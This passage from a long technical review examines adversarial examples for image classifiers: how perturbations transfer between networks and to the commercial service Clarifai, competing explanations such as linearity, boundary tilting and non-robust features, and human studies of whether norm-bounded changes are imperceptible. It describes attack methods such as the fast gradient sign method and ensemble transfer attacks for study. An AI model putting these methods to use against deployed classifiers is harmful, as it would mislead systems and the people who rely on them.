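| Perturbation for four networks at once | 17–18 | 0–6% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |

The small perturbations were close in size to those that Szegedy and colleagues made for AlexNet. They always fooled the network they were made for but rarely any other, and transfer became common only at about fourteen times the AlexNet distortion. The evidence from 2016 suggests that the AlexNet perturbations would mostly have failed on other networks, and the 2013 paper measured transfer only on digits. It is therefore misleading to combine the two best-known results of 2013 and say that nearly invisible changes to photographs fool many networks at once.

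A model that misclassifies an image under one perturbation may classify it correctly under a larger one in the same direction. Liu and colleagues changed one photograph by increasing amounts in a direction calculated for VGG-16 and gave the results to a ResNet. The ResNet misclassified the photograph in four separate ranges of perturbation size and classified it correctly between them.

Making one perturbation for several networks worked much better. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four networks and searched for a perturbation that made the averaged prediction wrong. The fifth network, not used in the search, classified at most 6% of the pictures correctly, even though these perturbations were smaller than those made for one network.

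### Does the chosen label transfer?

Szegedy and colleagues counted any wrong label from the second network as an error. Shalizi's notes describe a stricter test, in which the second network must also give the label the attacker chose. The 2013 tables don't report results for this test.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made to produce a chosen label on one network would produce the same label on another, and found that it almost never did. With a distortion of about 23 grey levels, the second network gave the chosen label for at most 4% of the pictures. When they searched for perturbations using four networks at once, a fifth network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, but the distortion was about 30 grey levels.

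Networks sometimes gave the same wrong label to a perturbed picture, even when the perturbation wasn't designed to produce a particular label. Liu and colleagues took untargeted perturbations made for VGG-16 and compared pairs of networks on the pictures that both misclassified. The two networks gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of those pictures, although there were 999 possible wrong labels.

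They also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and network design they didn't know. When they used four networks to make images aimed at a chosen label, Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the images and labels close to the chosen one for 18%. When they used only VGG-16, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai has its own set of labels, so the researchers had to judge which answers counted as close.

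### Transfer in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. This budget allows an RMS distortion of up to 16 grey levels, nearly ten times the AlexNet average. All the untargeted attacks in the table used ResNet-50 as the source network. The tested networks include ViT, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate instead of using convolutional layers.

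| Attack | Error of ResNet-50 | Error of VGG-16 | Error of ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MEF, the best gradient-based method | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS, the best method that transforms the image | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

An attack that takes ten small steps fools the source network almost every time but transfers worse than one that takes a single large step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the search exploits details of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. The better attacks avoid this by using gradients from many nearby or transformed versions of the picture, so the perturbation has to work on all of them. With these methods, a perturbation made for one convolutional network can now fool a network of a very different design about 90% of the time.

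Targeted transfer has improved too, though it remains harder. With the method that did best on average, VGG-16 gave the attacker's chosen label for 80.5% of the pictures, ViT for 41.5%, and an adversarially trained network for only 0.2%.

Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success for the untargeted attacks and don't subtract errors on the original pictures, so these results need the same caution as the 2013 table. On the adversarially trained network, the ten-step attack scores 39.7%, and MEF, which is far stronger elsewhere, scores only 47.6%. Most of each figure probably comes from the network's ordinary error, much like the 21.2% for the linear model with λ = 1.

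## Why do such small changes alter the prediction?

Researchers have no agreed answer, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026. An explanation has to account for why very small changes can alter the prediction, why random changes of the same size rarely do, why the same perturbation can cause errors in several models, and why simple linear classifiers fail too.

### Rare pockets near every image

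Szegedy and colleagues offered only a tentative explanation. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. To explain how the networks could still have high test accuracy, they compared the pockets to the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). A real number picked at random has zero probability of being rational, yet every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, adversarial examples might almost never appear in a test set and still lie close to nearly every test image.

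Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels each irrational number by its sign and each rational number by the opposite sign. It is right on practically every randomly chosen number, yet each of those numbers has a mislabelled number arbitrarily close to it. But they saw no reason why training should produce such a strange rule. The only reason the 2013 paper had suggested was the nonlinearity of deep networks.

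The analogy with the rational numbers can't be literally true of a neural network, because its scores change continuously with the pixels. If "airliner" scores higher than "pig" for one image, it also does so for every image close enough to that one, so a pocket must have some width, unlike a single rational number. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the scores for a handwritten 4 as they moved it steadily in one harmful direction, and found that the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of distances. They also thought finely scattered pockets would make transfer very surprising, because separately trained networks would need pockets in the same precise places.

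Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, suggested how wrong regions could arise between points that a classifier fits perfectly. They used two training points on a line, x = 0 with the label "minus" and x = 1 with the label "plus", and fitted two families of polynomials to them. The third-degree members are

f(x) = x³ − (1 − x)³
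g(x) = 2u³ − u, where u = 2x − 1

Both functions equal −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1, so both fit the training data. The first changes sign once, at 0.5. The second changes sign at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85, so it labels 0.8 "minus" even though the nearest training point is a "plus". At higher degrees, the stretches that the second family mislabels become narrower and more numerous, much like pockets.

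Barati and colleagues propose that something similar happens in networks. More data makes errors rarer, but the worst error shrinks more slowly. They concede that this does not explain why perturbations transfer between networks of different designs.

### How far each layer can stretch a change

The 2013 paper also includes a calculation of how unstable a network could be. A Lipschitz bound for a layer is a number L such that, for every input x and every change r,

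‖layer(x) − layer(x + r)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

If a layer's Lipschitz constant L is 3, a change of length 1 in its input changes its output by a length of at most 3. The next layer can stretch that change again, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network.

A typical layer of AlexNet multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. The last two operations never increase the distance between two outputs. The bound is therefore the matrix's operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Szegedy and colleagues computed this norm for each layer.

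| AlexNet layer | Bound |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product is 792,792. The average AlexNet perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 2.5, so this bound would allow a change in the final scores with an ℓ2 length of nearly two million.

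A large bound doesn't prove that any such change exists, because different layers may stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every pair of positive numbers unchanged, and the true bound is 1.

A small bound, by contrast, guarantees that sufficiently short perturbations cannot change the label. Suppose the top score exceeds the second-highest by 4. The shortest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers the first by 2 and raises the second by 2, so its length is √8, or about 2.8. If the network's bound is 1, no perturbation shorter than 2.8 can change the label. With AlexNet's bound, the same gap guarantees this only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0000036.

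Whether a bound is small depends on the gap between the scores. Dividing every weight and constant in the last layer by 1,000 divides the bound by 1,000, but it also divides the gaps by 1,000 and leaves every label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training. They also noted that the bounds don't explain why perturbations transfer.

### Many small changes that add up

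A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum of n input values, written w·x. A perturbation r changes the score as follows:

w·(x + r) = w·x + w·r

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker does most damage by changing every pixel by the full ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. In short, r = ε·sign(w), and the total shift in the score is

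w·r = ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

If the weights have an average size of m and the image has n pixels, the shift is ε·m·n. It therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05 and the budget is 0.1, each pixel contributes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the shift, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the attacker instead chose each sign by tossing a coin, most contributions would cancel, and the shift would average zero with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

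The chosen perturbation is therefore 28 times as effective as a typical random one of the same size. In general, the factor is √n for an image with n values, which is 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

Logistic regression turns a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of −2 gives "yes" a probability of 12%. Adding 3.92 to the score raises that probability to 87%, while a typical random change leaves it between 10.5% and 13.5%.

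Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks, though nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Many units pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units have a curved response but usually operate in its nearly straight middle part.

### The fast gradient sign method

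If the loss is roughly linear near an image, the same argument gives a quick attack on a deep network. With g as the input gradient, the loss near x is approximately

loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g·r

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the most damaging perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget is

r = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image, while the 2013 search needed a series of L-BFGS runs. They tested it on several MNIST classifiers with ε = 0.25.

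| Classifier | Error on perturbed digits | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, a linear model | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An RBF network gives a class high confidence only near certain points in image space, so it behaves much less linearly than the other two models. It still made many mistakes, but with almost no confidence, which fits the linear account. RBF networks generalise poorly, though, and the deeper networks with strongly nonlinear units that the team tried made many errors even on their training data. The researchers concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

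"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested the idea that the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out if many networks were averaged. Averaging twelve maxout networks gave little protection. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the digits perturbed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those perturbed to fool just one member.

The linear account explains transfer by the direction of the perturbation. A perturbation raises a second network's loss if it points broadly the same way as that network's gradient, and it doesn't have to reach a precise point. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task and so have similar gradients. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified a digit perturbed for the maxout network, they gave it the same wrong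 label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

### Is linearity the whole story?

The success of a one-step attack shows that the gradient is a useful guide, but not that the loss is linear. If it were, repeated small steps would work no better than one step of the full size. But in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, ten small steps fooled the source network about twice as often as one large step. Salvatore and colleagues also treat the advantage of repeated steps as evidence against the linear account.

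Tanay and Griffin questioned the argument from dimension. The shift w·r grows with the number of pixels, but the original score w·x may grow too. If both grow at the same rate, the prediction is no easier to change for a larger image.

One test of whether higher resolution makes a classifier fragile used a linear SVM to separate MNIST 3s from 7s, first with the original 28 × 28 digits and then with copies enlarged to 200 × 200. The error rate was 2.7% in both cases. To make 99% of the test digits fail, the perturbation needed an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small digits and 31 on the large ones. These lengths correspond to RMS distortions of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so an image with 51 times as many pixels needed almost the same change to each. The enlarged digits contain no extra strokes, so the test shows that higher resolution alone doesn't make a classifier fragile, but it doesn't settle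 what happens when additional pixels carry new information.

Their second test was a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They made 100 × 100 images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel in the right half about equally. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. This classifier has 10,000 inputs, so linearity in high dimensions isn't sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

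Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear models and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted. Those that fool deep networks on photographs are nearly invisible and look like fine static.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that image space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote a program that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to another. They applied it to the line between an image and its perturbed version from the fast gradient sign method. If the linear account were strictly true, the whole line would lie in one region.

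On one dataset, with ordinarily trained networks, the attack direction crossed many regions, a median of 1.36 times as many as a random direction over the same distance. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist perturbations had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so the robust networks were more linear than the fragile ones, which is the opposite of what the linear account implies.

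Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the account's basic assumption. They are right about the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. But they haven't ruled out a weaker version, in which the signs of the gradient stay mostly the same along the line, as the many-small-changes argument requires. The size of the change in the gradient doesn't show whether the signs stay the same. For example, if a gradient grew to three and a half times its original size without changing direction, it would differ from the original by 250%, and the attack would work even better than the linear formula predicts.

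### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed an alternative to the linearity explanation, based on where the training images lie. Real images fill only a thin part of image space. Training penalises a boundary that separates the classes badly within that part, but it has much less effect on where the boundary lies outside it. The boundary can therefore tilt until it is very close to the images without reducing accuracy.

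Suppose each image has two values, x_1 and x_2, where x_1 is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x_2 is always 0. The rule "label by the sign of x_1" is always right, and its boundary is 1 away from every image. The rule "label by the sign of x_1 + 10·x_2" is also always right, because x_2 is 0, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away from every image. An attacker can cross this second boundary with a small change to x_2, which never varied in the data.

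If an image had only two pixel values, a random step that was long enough would often cross the decision boundary too. In an image with thousands of values, a random step almost never points towards the boundary, which would explain why noise so rarely changes the prediction.

Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation, which limits the weights, controlled how far the boundary of an SVM tilted. Similarly, stronger weight decay made the linear classifiers of 2013 harder to fool. Tanay and Griffin's mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers, and they call their picture a severe oversimplification of what happens in a deep network.

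### Predictive patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks fail because they learn patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. The explanations so far all treat adversarial perturbations as some kind of defect in the classifier.

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. They scale each feature so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

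average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done the most harm possible to each image:

average of [ min over allowed r of y·f(x + r) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on unaltered images but not after an attacker has changed them. Suppose furriness has an average correlation of 0.6 with the correct class and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. Furriness is still useful at 0.5. A faint texture might also start at 0.6, but if the attacker can lower it by 0.9, it falls to −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it doesn't test them against an attacker.

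The main experiment asked whether a network can learn from such features alone. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set in four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
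4. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.

To a person, the labels in this set look wrong, but the new network classified unmodified test images with good accuracy. What people can see in the pictures had almost no connection with the new labels, so a network that learned only from that would have been right about 10% of the time. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats.

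A second version was a harder test. Each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The visible content then predicted the new labels perfectly, and a network that relied on it would have labelled the dogs in the test set "cat". Networks still learned the non-robust features, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes in reviewing the experiment.

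In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same numbers as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network, trained on the resulting pictures in the ordinary way, had good accuracy on normal test images and some resistance to perturbations, although its training included no adversarial examples. When they built the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

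This account explains well why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will probably find similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses a feature harms the predictions of every network that uses it. The account also fits the 2013 finding that perturbations transferred to a network trained on a separate half of MNIST.

### Objections to the feature account

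One objection is that the definition of a useful non-robust feature can include features whose useful part is robust. Suppose a feature is the sum of furriness and some fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The sum is useful because of the furriness and non-robust because of the fragile pattern, so it fits the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that such features can't explain the results from the relabelled dataset, because perturbations that altered only meaningless patterns would have taught the new network nothing about real images.

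Preetum Nakkiran found a way to make adversarial examples without using non-robust features. A network trained on them, with the attacker's labels, does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues concede the point and say their account does not rule out other causes. They argue that as long as useful non-robust features exist, networks will remain vulnerable unless training discourages them from using those features.

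*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these patterns are. If they were as good as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. As its title suggests, the paper rejects the idea that they are real features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues made the weaker claim that the patterns help a network predict labels, so their experiment can stand even if the objection is right.

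*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) gives a competing explanation with two causes. Some adversarial examples add or remove predictive features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed. Others, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots specific to one set of trained weights.

If this is right, the first kind should transfer and the second mostly should not. A mixture of the two would help explain why most of the 2013 perturbations failed to transfer between similar networks. But minimal perturbations would often fail to transfer anyway, so the low transfer rates don't show that there are two kinds.

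### How many dimensions does a class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class a probability above 0.9. This set includes images that no person would recognise as a cat.

To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After collecting up to a million such images, they measure in how many directions the images vary. If λ_1, λ_2 and so on are the variances along the main directions, the participation ratio is

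(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

Three equal variances give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy, and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second method, which compares the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

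Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set comes close to every point in image space. A photograph of a dog is then always near something that the network would confidently call a cat. In a simplified model, the class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and the squared distance to it from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size

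The first term arises because the squared difference between two random images averages 1/6 per pixel value, and moving along the ellipsoid can remove the difference in d directions but not in the other D − d. With D = 3,072, this term is 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060.

In simulations of the model, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows. So the model explains why the distance would shrink, but the distances it predicts are still larger than real adversarial perturbations.

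A high dimension also doesn't mean that a class takes up most of image space, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. Each of the ten sets has a dimension of around 3,060, yet they never overlap, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9 for the same image.

### What the test on 18 networks can show

If the account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between robustness and dimension. The table shows four of the networks. Its last two rows cover only classes for which some of the sampled images looked like the right animal.

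| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average |
| 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) |

The researchers also predicted that starting images would lie farther from lower-dimensional classes, and found this too. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the fragility, because nobody trained these networks specifically to have low-dimensional classes. Most had undergone some form of adversarial training, which could have increased their robustness and lowered the dimension separately. The network in the second row of the table also reaches 43% robust accuracy even though at least one of its classes still varies in nearly every direction.

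The sampling method is also a problem because every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. For N images of pure noise with D values each, the measured participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). A million noise images of CIFAR-10 size would give about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. At ImageNet size they would give about 131,000, also close to the reported value. In a fragile network, a tiny change to the noise is enough to produce a confident classification of "cat", so the samples are still nearly pure noise and have the dimension of noise. In a robust network, the search has to change the image much more, which removes more of the original variation.

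The measured dimension may therefore be largely a result of the fragility it is supposed to explain. A better test would reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and check whether robust accuracy rises. Until someone does this, the finding is better evidence of how widespread the fragility is than of what causes it.

### What each account explains

| Account | Small changes suffice | Random noise fails | Perturbations transfer | Linear models fail |
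|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | assumed | yes | no | no |
| Lipschitz bounds | allowed, not predicted | no | no | allowed, not predicted |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes, through similar weights | yes |
| Boundary tilting | yes | yes | not directly | yes, for some data |
| Non-robust features | yes | not directly | yes, through shared features | yes, if they use such features |
| High-dimensional classes | partly | no | no | untested |

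The linear account explains all four observations, but measurements on real networks contradict its strict form, and it doesn't predict which linear classifiers will be fragile. The feature account has the strongest experimental support, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data and observed the predicted change in the networks. However, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that it doesn't explain.

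The high dimension of image space explains why an image that the network confidently labels "cat" might lie near every image of a dog, but not why a random step so rarely reaches such an image. It also doesn't explain why a step that fools one network should fool another, since each network could have its own large region of these mislabeled images in a different place.

Several of these accounts can be true at once. A network may rely on faint patterns because they predict the label, and a decision boundary that depends on them can lie close to the data without reducing test accuracy. Such patterns extend over many pixels, so small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the score, while random changes mostly cancel out. None of these accounts yet predicts how large a perturbation must be to change a given deep network's classification.

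## Is a change inside the norm bound always imperceptible?

The explanations above assume that a person sees the same picture before and after the change. Szegedy and colleagues judged their changes "imperceptible" by eye and reported no test with human viewers. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi suggested an experiment with people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks.

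Many researchers still assume that a change inside the norm bound is imperceptible. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, define an attack as a change with a small norm that doesn't make a person misclassify the picture, and add that such attacks are "generally imperceptible to humans". But experiments with people show that a small norm, correct classification by people and imperceptibility don't always occur together.

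### What a test with people has to settle

A scratch across a photograph of a dog is easy to see, but the picture still shows a dog. Testing whether people notice a change may therefore give a different result from testing whether they still name the object correctly. The definition of an adversarial perturbation only requires that the correct name stay the same.

Whether people notice a change also depends on how they view the images. People can compare details when they see two versions side by side, but seeing a single picture is closer to how they normally see images. Viewing time matters because people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures if they see them for only a fraction of a second.

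*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes a test of colour and texture changes made without a norm bound. Workers saw an original photograph and an altered version side by side for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered version 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes. The paper concludes that people had a hard time telling the two apart.

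This is fair, but people did better than guessing. For each attack, at least ten workers judged each of 600 pairs. If those 6,000 judgements were independent, guessing would almost always give a figure between 48.7% and 51.3%.

Other experiments compare one change with another. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants saw a source image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Such a test ranks the changes by how similar the altered images look to the source, but it can't show that any of the changes is invisible.

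### The same picture with a large norm

Suppose a 28 × 28 black image contains a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels from white to black and 20 from black to white. A person sees the same stroke, but the norms are large:

- **ℓ0:** 40 pixels change.
- **ℓ1:** the changes add up to 40.
- **ℓ2:** the length is √40, or about 6.3.
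- **ℓ∞:** the largest change is 1, the most possible.

The perturbations that fooled the two sigmoid networks of 2013 had average ℓ2 lengths of only about 1.6 and 1.8. The usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3.

The same is true of photographs. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured two 32 × 32 pictures that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. A network labelled the altered picture of a dog "cat" and the altered picture of a horse "truck".

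| Norm | Size of these changes | Largest possible | Usual CIFAR-10 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | at least 3,010 | 3,072 | – |
| ℓ2 | at least 15.83 | 55.43 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | at least 0.87 | 1 | 0.031 |

The changes are about 30 times larger than the usual norm bounds allow, yet the animals look much the same. A classifier can therefore withstand every perturbation within its norm bound and still fail when the picture is moved slightly. Sharif and colleagues report that leading defences against norm-bounded attacks failed in this way.

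### A different picture with a small norm

Sharif and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which people notice a change even though its norm is small. They recruited 399 people for three studies, each using a different norm. Each person labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels for each.

In each study, one group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. The changes in the two altered sets were about the same size. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

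| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team altered the digits in the last column by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels. People rated their confidence in these labels at 4.19 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.47 for unaltered digits, so they evidently saw a different digit.

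The photographs are weaker evidence. For the images in the last column, average confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become hard to recognise without looking like something else. The limits were also high, since an ℓ2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

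Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that changes within a commonly used norm bound can alter an image's true label. They looked for "invariance adversarial examples", small changes that alter the true label but not the classifier's prediction. These are the opposite of adversarial perturbations, which change the prediction but not the true label.

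For each MNIST digit, their program searched the training images of other classes for the one closest to it after small shifts and rotations. It then used that image as a guide for altering the digit within the norm bound. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

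| Change | Digits with a new agreed label |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The results at 0.3 weaken the rounding argument for that budget. Rounding each pixel to black or white may recover the original digit, but people still see a faint new stroke as a stroke. At 0.4 an attacker can dim ink to 0.6 and brighten blank paper to 0.4, so a new stroke looks almost as bright as an old one. This probably explains why nearly all the handmade changes worked at 0.4.

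### Why a classifier can be too stable

One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a proven robust accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that their program had altered within this budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time. Its labels matched those given by people only 63% of the time, or 60% according to the paper's introduction. On the handmade digits, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

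The proof is mathematically correct, but it relies on the original label being right throughout the norm ball, even for images that people label differently. This is the weakness of the corrupted-instance definition described earlier.

The error is unavoidable once the ball is too large. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true label:

ε* = min ‖r‖ such that the true label of x + r differs from that of x

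Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance ε* from x. If the budget ε is larger than ε*, the ball of radius ε around x contains an image x′ with a different true label, so a classifier that gives the whole ball one label must be wrong about either x or x′. If ε is smaller than ε*, every image in the ball has the same true label as x, but the ball may exclude larger changes that are harmless.

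No single ℓ2 budget solves both problems. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. Since no pixel can change by more than 1, the change has an ℓ2 length of at most √20, or about 4.5. The harmless one-pixel shift of the stroke above had a length of 6.3. A budget large enough to allow that shift would also allow changes like the one from 3 to 5.

Training against perturbations made the classifiers agree with people less often. On digits whose label had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time. A network trained with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues to withstand perturbations of up to 0.3 never did. The samples were small, because the program had changed the agreed label of only 21 of its 100 digits. But the pattern held across networks trained with different budgets, with larger budgets leading to less agreement.

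Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so images halfway between two digits hardly occur. A classifier can then rely on crude clues. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and a perturbation of 0.4 doesn't remove that clue. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but still less often than the ordinary network did.

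The standard MNIST budget is too large for some digits, but the evidence for photographs doesn't show the same, because it comes from changes larger than the standard photograph budgets allow. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, while the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. They also cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print.

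### Do the perturbations affect people too?

A perturbation that leaves an image's correct label unchanged might still influence what people see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes an experiment designed to detect even a weak influence. The researchers gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does, and then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The norm bound was 32/255, which is large enough for people to notice the change on a screen.

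Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down, so the changes were the same size but no longer lined up with the picture.

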